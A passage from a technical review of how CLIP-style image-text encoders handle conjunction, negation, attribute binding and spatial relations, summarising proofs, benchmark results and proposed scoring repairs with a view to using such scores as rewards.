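*On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) had already given a shorter impossibility proof that covers any pair of encoders compared by cosine. Such a system "respects" basic descriptions if every true description has a cosine of exactly 1 with the image. It respects "or" and "and" if true compound descriptions also score exactly 1, and it respects negation if every false description scores exactly −1. Brody proved that no system can respect basic descriptions, "or", "and" and negation all at once.

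If true captions must score 1 and false captions −1, cosine similarity cannot score both "a cat" and "a cat or a dog" correctly for a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog. The cat picture must score 1 with both captions, so all three vectors point the same way. The dog picture must score 1 with "a cat or a dog", so its vector points that way too. But "a cat" is false of the dog picture, so their vectors should point in opposite directions.

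This contradiction arises even without "and" or "or" in the descriptions. A picture of a cat and a dog together must score 1 with both "a cat" and "a dog", so the two descriptions must have the same vector. The picture of the dog alone then scores 1 with "a cat", even though it contains no cat. Exact scores are therefore impossible whenever one picture fits two descriptions and another fits only one of them.

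Brody described the result as a limiting case and left open what happens if a true description only has to reach a cosine of 1 − ε. A small ε doesn't help if false descriptions must still score close to −1. Let θ be the largest angle allowed between an image and a true description. The dog picture is within θ of "a dog", which is within θ of the picture with both animals, which is within θ of "a cat". The dog picture is therefore within 3θ of "a cat", but because that description is false, they should be at least 180° − θ apart. Both conditions can hold only if θ is at least 45°, which means accepting true descriptions with cosines as low as 0.71.

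A reward only needs false descriptions to score lower than true ones, though, not to point the opposite way. With "cat" and "dog" at right angles, the picture of both animals scores 0.71 with each word, the dog picture scores 1 with "dog" and 0 with "cat", and a pass mark of 0.5 classifies everything correctly. CLIP's real vectors allow something similar for single concepts. *SpaceVLM* (2025) found that pictures of one class form a compact cluster that a single cosine threshold can separate from the rest. Brody's proof therefore rules out perfect scores but not useful ones. It also doesn't address colour swaps, because binding isn't one of its requirements.

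### What a real model could escape

Kang and colleagues state their conditions as inequalities, and the last part of the binding condition requires only that the two scenes have a cosine below 1. The proofs replace these inequalities with the much stronger requirement of a single best position. For example, we can scale the shared vector for the car, the ball and the two colours to length 0.95, and then add a component of length 0.31 in an unused direction, positive for one pairing and negative for the other. Both scenes still match their own objects better than any absent object, and the cosine between them is about 0.8, so the binding condition holds.

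The other two conflicts can be avoided in similar ways. If Q's and R's displacements are at right angles instead of opposite, P's displacement can point partly towards both. If all negated descriptions share a component in one "negation" direction, "not a chair" and "not a penguin" end up close together. Alshehri and colleagues found such a direction in CLIP's text vectors. It was fairly consistent across concepts, but too weak to reverse the rankings. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also looks for a negation direction. It accepts that a single vector is a poor basis for binding and negation, but also attributes CLIP's difficulty with negation to the rarity of negated captions in its training data.

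The simulation with random noise doesn't rule out these escapes, because random noise carries no information about which colour goes with which object, whereas a trained encoder could learn a component that does. Kang and colleagues have shown that binding disappears if a scene is the sum of its objects and a colour shifts every object in the same way.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested how far CLIP fits this description. In rendered scenes with two objects, sums of whole-object vectors accounted for up to 84% of the variation in image vectors and 92% in text vectors. Sums of vectors for separate concepts, such as colour and shape, accounted for up to 71% in image vectors and 84% in text vectors. CLIP therefore represents a scene roughly as the sum of its objects, but each object's vector contains information that the sum of its concept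 vectors lacks. This agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that each encoder holds binding information that is not reflected in the cosine between image and text vectors.

Uselis and colleagues suggest that the failure arises because CLIP has no simple rule for combining "red" and "cube" into "red cube". They trained small networks to predict CLIP's image vectors from a list of each object's properties. For combinations left out of training, the predicted vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. If the image and text encoders each represent combinations in their own irregular way, their vectors may not match for unfamiliar combinations.

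Multiplication would be a simple way to distinguish which color goes with which shape. If red is 1, blue is 2, cube is 3 and sphere is 4, adding all four numbers gives 10 for either pairing. Multiplying each object's color by its shape before adding gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 for a red cube and a blue sphere, and 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 for a blue cube and a red sphere.

Dual encoders can learn rules like this. Uselis and colleagues trained new ones on synthetic scenes, using 512-dimensional vectors and the usual cosine and contrastive objective. They tested them only on objects whose combinations of properties had never appeared in training. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects included in training increased from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 models, the ones most accurate on new objects also had the vectors that best fitted a formula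 with products.

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, reached a similar conclusion using pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, rotation and three other attributes. They trained small CLIP models from scratch and tested whether the models could pick the right caption over one with an attribute swapped between two digits. When the training data resembled web data, accuracy was between 50% (chance) and 74%. It rose to 98–100% with a larger model, larger batches and ideal data, in which every picture had two digits and every caption described both in detail. Enlarging the model and batches without improving the data didn't make the models reliably match attributes to the right digits. A major obstacle was that web captions tend to favour the most prominent object, so a model can match them to images without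 learning which attribute belongs to which object.

Both studies contradict the claim by Kang and colleagues that retraining can't fix the problem. However, the two studies used small synthetic worlds, and existing CLIP models fall far short of this standard. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* found that all nine CLIP versions became less accurate as more of the pairings were ones they hadn't seen in training. Some reported gains in binding may therefore come from memorizing familiar pairs.

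Crowded scenes are also difficult for cosine similarity. For a fixed instruction, the cosine is a linear function of the normalised image vector, so it can use only information that a linear readout can extract. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. They measured how much its summary vector revealed about which colour went with which shape, beyond what could be inferred from knowing which colours and shapes were present. A linear readout recovered 0.8% of this information, and a readout that could also multiply the vector's entries together recovered 38%. A readout with access to the separate vectors for all regions of the picture recovered 94%.

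### Scoring patches against words

Kang and colleagues' remedy keeps those separate vectors. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each, and its text encoder computes one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary CLIP scoring discards all of these except one summary vector for the image and one for the text. Kang and colleagues instead compute the cosine between every token and every patch, which gives a 30 by 197 grid of numbers. They leave CLIP unchanged and use a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, to turn the grid into a score.

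The grid's columns record where things are in the picture and its rows keep the words in order, which is information the summary vectors can lose. Words such as "above" and "not" have no visible counterpart, and their rows were mostly noise. Kang and colleagues replaced each of these rows with a fixed random pattern that labels the word. They trained the scorer on about 20,000 examples, pairing each correct match with a close alternative, such as the same objects with their colours swapped or positions reversed.

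Accuracy improved on all eight of their test sets, compared with the CLIP model that supplied the vectors:

| Test set | Skill | CLIP | Patch-to-word scorer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-bind | Binding | 20.2% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Natural Colors | Binding | 63.1% | 95.7% | 50% |
| Visual Genome attributes | Binding | 61.8% | 68.1% | 50% |
| WhatsUp | Space | 30.5% | 63.7% | 25% |
| COCO positions | Space | 48.9% | 72.4% | 50% |
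| Visual Genome positions | Space | 51.5% | 67.0% | 50% |
| NegBench, COCO images | Negation | 41.5% | 48.6% | 25% |
| NegBench, VOC images | Negation | 37.9% | 49.0% | 25% |

The gains are large for spatial relations and uneven for binding. On the Visual Genome attributes, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words scored even higher, at 72.4%.

The improvement comes from more than the extra training. A scorer trained on synthetic pictures reached 62.6% on WhatsUp, while CLIP fine-tuned on the same pictures reached 25.5% and a small network given only the two summary vectors reached 25.4%, both close to chance. This supports keeping the patches, although 20,000 examples may be too few to teach CLIP a new way of building its summary vectors. The scorer's design also matters. Its accuracy fell to 48.6% without the fixed rows for relation words, and to 29.4% with a small transformer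 in place of the convolutional network.

The method lowered accuracy at naming flower species from 67.7% to 43.7%. Long captions remained difficult even when a language model shortened them first. On a test with swapped nouns in natural sentences, the score rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%.

The main uncertainty in using the scorer as a reward is how it scores partly achieved goals. The tests measure how often it picks the right match from a few options, so they give little information about the size of the gaps between scores. Training against swapped colours and reversed positions teaches it to give those errors lower scores, but doesn't directly teach it how to score an image that has the red cube but is missing the sphere beside it.

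## Tests of whether "A and B" is scored as a conjunction

Alshehri and colleagues tested for conjunction on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have labelled the objects. For each pair of objects, they used CLIP to score the photographs against a caption such as "a cat and a dog", then compared the average scores of photographs containing both objects, only the first, only the second, and neither.

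The group with both objects ranked first for only 60% of pairs. If "A and B" were scored as a conjunction, that group would rank first for every pair. For the remaining pairs, a group with just one of the objects ranked first.

A simple average doesn't predict the 60% figure either, because if each object added its share to the score, photographs with both would still win almost every time. Other objects in the photographs may be part of the explanation. In the idealised case where a picture's vector is the scaled sum of its objects' vectors, a picture of a cat alone has a cosine of 0.71 with "a cat and a dog", but a picture of a cat, a dog and six other things has only 0.5. The 60% figure is therefore evidence against a conjunction but not, on its own, evidence for an average.

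The results also vary a lot from pair to pair:

| Pair | Chance that a photograph with both outscores one without both | Photographs in the top ten that lack an object |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 85% | 0 |
| Car, cow | 92% | 5 |
| Fork, laptop | 83% | 8 |
| Stop sign, bus | 60% | 10 |

The pair "car and cow" does better than "cat and dog" on the overall measure, yet half of its top ten photographs do not show both. Few photographs contain a car and a cow together, so if even a small share of the others score highly, they can fill half of the top ten.

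### The mean against the minimum

Alshehri and colleagues also scored each photograph against the two objects separately and checked which combination of the two scores best predicted its score for "A and B". The rank correlation was 0.82 for the mean and 0.74 for the minimum.

The gap between these correlations is small, but it suggests that the minimum predicts little about CLIP's score that the mean doesn't. The mean and the minimum are themselves closely correlated, at about 0.87 for two independent scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If CLIP's score were the mean plus unrelated noise, its correlation of 0.82 with the mean would imply a correlation of about 0.82 × 0.87 = 0.71 with the minimum, close to the measured 0.74. If it were the minimum plus unrelated noise, its correlation of 0.74 with the minimum would imply only about 0.64 with the mean, well below the measured 0.82. These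 calculations are rough, but the mean still fits better if the two separate scores tend to rise and fall together.

The comparison can't rule out every other scoring rule, because CLIP's cosines lie in a narrow band where the product ranks images almost exactly as the mean does. For example, cosines of 0.28 and 0.20 have an arithmetic mean of 0.240 and a geometric mean of 0.237. A product of raw cosines would also fail as a conjunction, because the cosine for a missing object is well above 0.

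### Changing "and" to "or"

Another way to test for a conjunction is to change the operator and see whether the ranking of the photographs changes. When Alshehri and colleagues replaced "and" with "or", the old and new rankings correlated at 0.94, about the same as for a trivial rewording (0.95). Replacing one object, such as changing "cat and dog" to "bird and dog", lowered the correlation to 0.47. For unrelated captions it was 0.27.

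The paper's text gives 0.94 for the operator and 0.47 for the object, but the figure caption gives 0.93 and 0.64, so the size of the effect of replacing an object is uncertain. In both versions, it is much larger than the effect of replacing "and".

A scorer that treated "and" and "or" logically would still rank images somewhat similarly for both, since a photograph with both objects satisfies both captions. If it scored "and" as the minimum of two independent, uniformly distributed scores and "or" as the maximum, the correlation would be 0.5. CLIP's correlation is 0.93 or 0.94, which is strong evidence that the choice between "and" and "or" has almost no effect on its rankings.

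### What the rest of the text vector contributes

Alshehri and colleagues split text vectors into a weighted sum of the vectors for "A" and "B" plus a remainder, and measured the weights for 3,081 pairs of COCO objects. The first object's share of the total weight was typically 0.52 for "A and B", 0.53 for "A or B" and 0.51 for "neither A nor B". The two objects therefore have nearly equal weight in the sum for all three operators.

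The remainder's influence depends on how much it varies from image to image. Let G be its share of the variation in scores. If both components vary normally and independently, the chance that adding the remainder reverses the order of two random images is

1/2 − (1/π) · arcsin(√(1 − G))

When G is 0.1, it reverses about one pair in ten, and when G is 0.01, about one in thirty. The formula is approximate for CLIP, where the sizes of the two components had an average correlation of about 0.31.

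Alshehri and colleagues then multiplied the remainder by increasingly large factors to see whether it held usable logic. For "no A", the chance that a photograph without the object outscored one with it rose from 12% to about 66%, so CLIP's weak negation signal is partly usable once amplified. Amplification couldn't help with "neither A nor B", because the remainder itself gave higher scores to photographs containing the objects.

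For "and", the gain was marginal. The remainder alone ranked photographs with both objects above the others more often than chance, but it may not encode "and", because the remainder for "neither A nor B" was also highest when both objects were present. Both remainders may instead respond to how prominent the named objects are.

### Evidence from other tests

*Logic Unseen* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested more natural sentences. Its benchmark, LogicBench, pairs each human-written caption with three wrong versions that language models wrote and experts checked. The task is to pick the right caption for the image. On captions with a conjunction, the smaller CLIP model got 44.1% right and the larger one 41.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions with swapped words, got 61.0%. People got 96.3% across all the image questions.

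One example uses a photograph of a man holding a spatula and a pan. Changing "spatula" to "book" in the caption lowered CLIP's score from 28.98 to 24.94, but changing "a spatula and a pan" to "a spatula or a pan" raised it to 29.44. This agrees with the operator swaps on COCO. However, a man holding both things is also holding one or the other, so the "or" caption is still true, though it describes the photograph less well. Some of the errors on LogicBench may also be cases where the model preferred a true but worse caption.

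Retraining on 475,624 captions, three quarters of them deliberately wrong, raised the smaller CLIP's conjunction score to 87.1%. Much of this gain may not come from better matching of images to logic. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the multiple-choice task, the model got 91.3% of all image questions right but almost completely lost the ability to find the image for a caption. On COCO, its first choice was correct 0.16% of the time. A model that can barely match images to captions can't reach 91% by using the images, so it has probably learned to recognise the wording of the wrong captions.

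*Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for producing heat maps of the image regions that most affect CLIP's score. Using 60 COCO photographs, the paper compares the heat map for a two-word phrase, such as "young horse", with different combinations of the maps for the two words. For phrases with an adjective, adding the two maps gave a similarity of 0.975 to the phrase's map, taking the maximum at each point gave 0.962, and multiplying them gave 0.787. The order was the same for phrases with a verb.

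The heat maps can't show that the scores add too. They are built from gradients, and the gradient of a product a · b is b times the gradient of a plus a times the gradient of b, so a scorer that multiplied the parts would also produce a weighted sum of two maps. A scorer that took the minimum would highlight only the weaker part, so the result is stronger evidence against a minimum than against a product.

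The scores from the same experiment are more informative. When a photograph showed a horse but nothing white, "white horse" usually scored a little lower than "horse" and higher than "white". An average would also fall between those two scores, but a t-norm can never exceed the lower one. However, scores for different texts aren't strictly comparable, and the experiment tested one object with an attribute or action, not two objects.

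*NSFL* (Vexler, Idan and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed examples from BLIP, another image-text model. On one image, "dog" scored 0.35, "giraffe" 0.20 and "dog and giraffe" 0.27, almost exactly the average. On another, "dog" scored 0.35 and "man" 0.30, but "dog and man" scored 0.44, which is too high to be an ordinary average of the two. A combined score could be this high if the model added the text vectors for "dog" and "man" and rescaled the sum to length 1. It would still rank images in the same order as the average would.

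### How well established the average is

It is well established that CLIP does not require both objects when a prompt joins two everyday objects with "and". The claim that it averages the two is less secure, because the near-equal weights in the text vector and the comparison of correlations both come from one study of one CLIP model. A rank correlation of 0.82 also leaves about a third of the variation in rankings unexplained.

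A model could also fail these tests because it recognizes A or B poorly, even if it combines them correctly. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compared images of the same class with and without a given feature and found that the two groups had almost identical average CLIP scores on datasets of birds and monuments. No rule for combining the parts can correct for scores that barely change when a feature is present. This is less of a problem for COCO objects, since a photograph containing an object scores higher than one without it 88% of the time.

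A more direct test would measure how much adding a dog raises the score with and without a cat in the picture. An average would give the same increase in both cases, while a conjunction would give an increase only when the cat is present. The four groups of photographs would allow this comparison, but Alshehri and colleagues report only which groups score higher, not how much each object adds. When the score is used as a reward, the size of the increase matters as much as the order of the groups.

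### Goals that require something to be absent

A goal such as "a car but no traffic light" is also a conjunction, in which one part is an absence. CLIP does worse on these goals than on those with "and". Alshehri and colleagues found that for "neither A nor B", photographs with neither object did not have the highest average score for any pair. For "no X", a photograph without X outscored one with it only 11% of the time. A model that ignored both "no" and X would get 50%, so CLIP tends to give higher scores to photographs containing the object that should be absent. For versions fine-tuned on negated or reordered captions, the figure was between 9% and 19%.

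Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, explain this with a simplified model in which an image has a component of zero or more along each object's direction. Compare two images that differ only in whether a traffic light is present. The score of the image without it, minus the score of the image with it, is

−(the image's traffic-light component) × (the text's traffic-light component)

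The right image scores higher only if the text vector's traffic-light component is negative. But training the caption to match its own images doesn't push the component below zero, because those images have no traffic light and the component doesn't affect their scores. With the vector's length fixed at 1, the best value is 0, so a traffic light leaves an image's score unchanged instead of lowering it.

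This argument covers only the part of contrastive training that pulls matching pairs together. The part that pushes false pairs apart could make the component negative. Kim and colleagues argue that this second part would mostly teach a general response to the word "without", but they reach that conclusion by treating a caption's vector as a sum of word vectors.

Their experiments show that newer and larger encoders have the same problem. In their test, every image contains the wanted object and only some also contain the unwanted one. Nine encoders, including several versions of SigLIP 2, had a mean average precision between 61% and 63%, and the largest did no better than the smallest. With two wanted objects and one unwanted, the range was 58% to 61%.

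For the largest SigLIP 2 model, removing the unwanted object's direction from the text vector raised the two-object result from 61.5% to 78.6%. Subtracting a separate penalty when the image matched the unwanted object raised the result to 87.1%. The penalty depends on the image's cosine similarity with that object, which can be high even when the object is absent.

### Applying the logic outside the model

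The repair from Alshehri and colleagues, called score editing, applies the same idea to "and", "or" and "not". A language model first splits the caption into its concepts and the operator joining them. CLIP then scores the image against each concept s separately, and a fixed curve turns each cosine into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(30 · (s − 0.22))

Here s is the concept's cosine, and σ is the sigmoid function. For SigLIP 2, the midpoint is 0.05 instead of 0.22. These constants gave the best accuracy on logic tests built from COCO training photographs, so p needn't match the true share of images that contain the object. All concepts also share one curve.

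For a concept that should be absent, the method replaces p with 1 − p. For "and", it combines the values with the harmonic mean, which for two parts is 2pq/(p + q). This is never higher than the arithmetic or geometric mean, and it is 0 if either part is 0. It isn't a t-norm, because it combines 0.25 and 1 into 0.4, where a t-norm would give 0.25.

The method doesn't use this result as the final score, because the original cosine also reflects style, setting and layout. Instead, it adjusts the cosine by the difference between the logical result and a plain average:

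new score = old cosine + (1/30) · (log-odds of the logical result − log-odds of the average)

An image with cosines of 0.28 and 0.20 with the two objects has calibrated values of about 0.86 and 0.35. Their average is 0.61 and their harmonic mean is 0.50, so the score falls by about 0.014. The score doesn't change when both parts match equally well.

Alshehri and colleagues tested this on FACTOR-Bench, their own set of questions. Each question has an image and two captions, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For an image with a car but no bicycle, an "and" question offers "car" and "car and bicycle", and an "or" question offers "car or bicycle" and "car and bicycle".

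| Model | "And" | "Or" | All five operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.7% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | 76.7% | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| NegCLIP | 96.0% | 53.3% | 67.2% |
| NegationCLIP | 91.3% | 62.7% | 73.2% |
| CLIP with score editing | 84.7% | 90.7% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP 2 with score editing | 89.3% | 98.7% | 90.7% |

Score editing gives the best overall results, but two fine-tuned models do better than edited CLIP on "and". This doesn't show that they have learned conjunction, because a scorer that averages over the objects in the caption would also prefer "car" to "car and bicycle" for an image with only a car, since the missing bicycle lowers the average. NegCLIP is close to chance on the "or" questions, which do require attention to the operator.

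On NegBench's four-option questions about negation in COCO images, score editing raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.3% to 60.3% and SigLIP 2's from 27.2% to 65.2%. Kim and colleagues measured 24.4% for ordinary CLIP on these questions, so CLIP's baseline is uncertain. Score editing had almost no effect on ordinary image search.

The best rule for "and" depended on the test. On FACTOR-Bench, the minimum reached 87.5%, the product 86.8% and the harmonic mean 85.5%. On NegBench, whose captions are closer to natural language, the harmonic mean reached 60.3%, the minimum 56.1% and the product 47.8%. A rule closer to the arithmetic mean did better still, at 61.7%. A likely reason is that a strict rule gives more weight to a mistake about a single concept.

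The main tests cover only one or two concepts. A smaller set of 145 questions covers three or four concepts, and score editing raised CLIP's accuracy on it from 73.8% to 95.2%. These questions are about which objects are present and which are absent, as in "A and B and no C" versus "no A and B and C". They don't test whether an image with three of four wanted objects scores too high.

Vexler and colleagues tested searches for three objects together. SigLIP's mean average precision on COCO was 0.166 for two objects and 0.093 for three. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since fewer photographs contain all three. Their correction for two-object searches doubles the score for the whole caption and subtracts the higher of the two objects' separate scores, which penalises images that match only one part. It improved BLIP's results by 26% for two objects, and a milder version improved them by 19%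 for three. The same corrections worsened SigLIP's results by 7% and 8% respectively.

Any such repair depends on how well the encoder recognises each part. On FACTOR-Bench, edited CLIP answered 90.4% of questions correctly when it could reliably detect every object in the question, but 76.0% when it detected at least one poorly. In searches of text documents, Vexler and colleagues found that combining the parts' raw scores with the minimum, the product or the Łukasiewicz rule gave worse results than scoring the whole query at once. The Łukasiewicz rule gave 22–41% of the candidates a score of 0, depending on the encoder.

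## Tests with all the parts present but wrongly joined

Even a perfect detector for each object can't distinguish a picture of a cube to the left of a sphere from one of a cube to the right of a sphere. Both pictures contain a cube and a sphere, so both get the same two scores. Any method of combining those scores, such as taking the minimum, product or average, therefore gives both pictures the same overall score.

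Scoring each object's position separately doesn't solve the problem. For "the cube is left of the sphere", any pair of separate conditions that accepts every correct picture also accepts some incorrect ones. Measuring from the left edge of the picture, the conditions must accept the cube at 1 with the sphere at 2, and the cube at 3 with the sphere at 4. They therefore also accept the cube at 3 with the sphere at 2, which puts the cube on the right. Stricter conditions, such as "the cube is in the left half and the sphere is in the right half", guarantee the relation but reject correct pictures that have both objects in the same half.

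A designer can make the relation a separate part, and any t-norm will then give a low score to a picture that fails it. But the scorer for that part has to assess both objects together and distinguish their roles. Binding is easier, because "a red cube" can be a single part that concerns only one object. An aggregator fails to detect colour swaps only when the parts are separate words or concepts, such as "red" and "cube".

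### Three designs

The two captions in each *Winoground* example contain the same words, as in "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote 400 such pairs and found a photograph for each caption. The text score measures how often a model chooses the right caption for both images, the image score measures how often it chooses the right image for both captions, and the group score requires both. To pass an example on the group score, a model must score both correct pairings above both incorrect ones. Random scores do this 16.7% of the time, in 4 of the 24 possible orderings. In 2022, CLIP had a group score of 8.0% and the best model 14.5%, compared with 85.5% for people.

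The caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" describes a zebra, and understanding it depends on more than how words combine. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

The ARO test (Attribution, Relation and Order) from Yuksekgonul and colleagues is narrower and much larger, with over 50,000 cases. In each case, the model must pick the right caption for one image. For relations, the choice may be between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". For attributes, the wrong caption may describe a crouched cat and an open door as an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP got 63% of the relations and 62% of the attributes right, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third task, the model picks from the original caption and four scrambled versions.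 CLIP chose the original for 46% of COCO images, compared with 20% for guessing.

A test of this kind is flawed if a model can reject the wrong caption without the picture, such as one in which grass eats a horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) checked for this flaw by having two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, choose the higher-rated caption. These models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing test tasks.

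Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement by asking ChatGPT for wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, then removing by hand any that happened to be true of the image. They balanced the remaining examples so that, for any given margin, the text-only models scored the right caption higher by that margin as often as they scored the wrong one higher. The text-only models then picked the right caption about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

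The wrong captions in SugarCrepe replace something, add something or swap two things. One swap changes "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" so that the group swings the racket and the man watches. The results separate missing parts from wrongly joined ones:

| Error in the wrong caption | CLIP (small) | Best of 17 CLIP models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
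| Attribute replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |

The best models nearly match people when a caption names a wrong object, but even the best is right only about two thirds of the time when the caption has all the right objects in the wrong roles.

### Dual encoders in 2026

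Newer dual encoders have improved only slightly on these problems. *CR3* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists a large SigLIP 2 model with a Winoground group score of 16.0%, still slightly below chance.

The two photographs in a Winoground pair also differ in much more than the relation being tested, which can make an example easier or harder for unrelated reasons. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) removes most of these differences. Delisle and Perona generated 80 realistic scenes with many objects and used an image model to make about 22 versions of each, with one change per version. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with 97% in Winoground and similar tests. Some edits change one property, such as turning a red tin blue. Others swap properties between two objects, turning a red tin and a blue bottle into a blue tin and a red bottle.

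All 22 dual encoders had group scores below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The best, a SigLIP 2 model, reached 13.9%, although it scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an earlier test with the same format and chance level. Group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% when the edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 encoders scored 5.8% or less when two objects exchanged colours.

The exception was DreamLIP, which scored 18.6% on colour exchanges. Its developers gave each training image a detailed new caption and trained the model to match parts of that caption as well as the whole. The result fits the finding by Gurung and colleagues that captions describing only the most prominent object hinder binding, though 18.6% is barely above chance.

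### Why group scores fall below chance

Delisle and Perona interpret the very low scores on colour exchanges as a systematic preference for the wrong pairing. But the cause could be the one already suggested for Winoground's low image scores, that one image scores higher under both captions, as in this invented example:

| Caption | Image with red tin, blue bottle | Image with blue tin, red bottle |
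|---|---|---|
| "a red tin and a blue bottle" | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "a blue tin and a red bottle" | 0.29 | 0.34 |

This scorer picks the right caption for each image but fails the image score, and therefore the group score, perhaps because the objects in the second image are larger or clearer. A pure bag of words would also fail every time, because it always scores the two captions equally, but neither scorer prefers the wrong pairing.

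*Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposed a measure that removes such general advantages. It checks whether the scores of the two correct pairings add up to more than those of the two wrong ones. In the table, 0.30 + 0.34 is more than 0.33 + 0.29, so the example passes. Guessing passes half the time. On Winoground, a small SigLIP model had a group score of 10.25% but a matching score of 67%. On ColorSwap, a test with exchanged colours, the two scores were 30.3% and 88%.

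Dual encoders therefore carry some signal about how the parts are joined, but it is often smaller than the effect of image differences unrelated to the instruction. The matching score uses the constraint that each of the two images belongs to exactly one of the two captions. A plain cosine reward cannot use this constraint because it is computed from only one row of the table. A policy trained on "a red tin and a blue bottle" would earn 0.30 for the correct scene and 0.33 for the wrong one.

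### Multimodal language models

Models that process the image and text together do much better. Qian and colleagues give these Winoground results:

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (dual encoder) | 38.3% | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.5% | 25.3% | 19.8% |
| InternVL3-8B after extra training | 72.0% | 45.0% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 28.1% |
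| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after extra training | 75.1% | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 58.3% | 44.3% |
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |

The extra training was reinforcement learning on 18,900 examples, each with two similar images and their captions. The models had to choose an image, choose a caption or label a pair as matching or not, and received a reward when the answer was exactly right. Most of the gain was in choosing images.

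GPT-4.1 did better still. Zhu and colleagues measured its group scores at 69.75% on Winoground and 91.1% on ColorSwap. They describe its matching score of 91.4% on Winoground as surpassing people, but the human figure of 85.5% is a group score, which is harder to achieve, so the comparison favours the model.

A model's choice between two images can also depend on their order. When Delisle and Perona showed Gemini 2.5 Flash two images and a caption, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0% if it came second, so they asked every question in both orders. On a sample of 200 CompoSET examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a group score of 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. Order doesn't affect a judge that scores one image at a time, so these numbers may understate how well such models would work as rewards. Stronger models have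 also appeared since.

Much of the advantage seems to depend on processing the image and text together until the model answers. *MLLMCLIP* (2026) found that multimodal language models did consistently well on SugarCrepe when asked multiple-choice questions. Versions fine-tuned to produce a single vector for each input did substantially worse.

### Binding information that the cosine ignores

A dual encoder could fail these tests because its vectors don't record which colour belongs to which object, or because the image and text vectors record it in different ways. Koishigarina and colleagues tested each of CLIP's encoders separately. For each object type, they trained a linear classifier to name that object's colour from the vector for a two-object scene. The classifier for cubes, for example, had to output "red" for a scene with a red cube and a blue cylinder. The test scenes used colour-shape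 combinations that were not in the training set.

On CLEVR scenes with eight possible colours, the classifiers were 96% accurate on image vectors and 100% accurate on text vectors. CLIP picked a scene's caption over the same caption with the colours swapped only 58% of the time, and 50% of the time on pictures of coloured animals.

A classifier that knew only which two colours were present could be right a little over half the time, so one in eight is too low a baseline for the 96%. For a better baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Classifiers got 66% from these encoders' image vectors and 85% from their text vectors. CLIP's vectors clearly contain more information than these, although the margin for text is modest. CLIP's image result also depends on simple scenes, since accuracy fell to around 60% as the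 number of objects rose towards ten.

A second experiment used images full of green spheres and red cubes. Half of the images also contained a single red sphere. This extra object adds no new colour or shape, so only the combination of the two sets it apart. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected it over 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene. Matching the same images to captions gave results no better than chance.

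Their repair leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the text vector by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score = v · (A t)

They trained A with the usual contrastive objective and added captions with swapped words as wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing between the correct and swapped captions rose from 58% to 95% on new combinations in CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on the coloured animals. With a smaller CLIP model and a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy rose from 63% to 82% on ARO's relations, from 63% to 69% on its attributes, and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The matrix has 262,000 parameters, compared with the CLIP model's 151 million. The matrix made CLIP slightly worse at naming single objects.

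Only part of the SugarCrepe gain comes from learning about swaps. A matrix trained on COCO without any swapped captions reached 69%. That matrix got only 59% on ARO's relations, so the swapped captions were essential there.

The repair would be convenient for a reward model because A t needs to be computed only once per instruction. But all the binding tests kept the image fixed and varied the caption, so they don't show how often the repaired score would rank a correct image above one with the colours swapped.

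### Training on hard negatives

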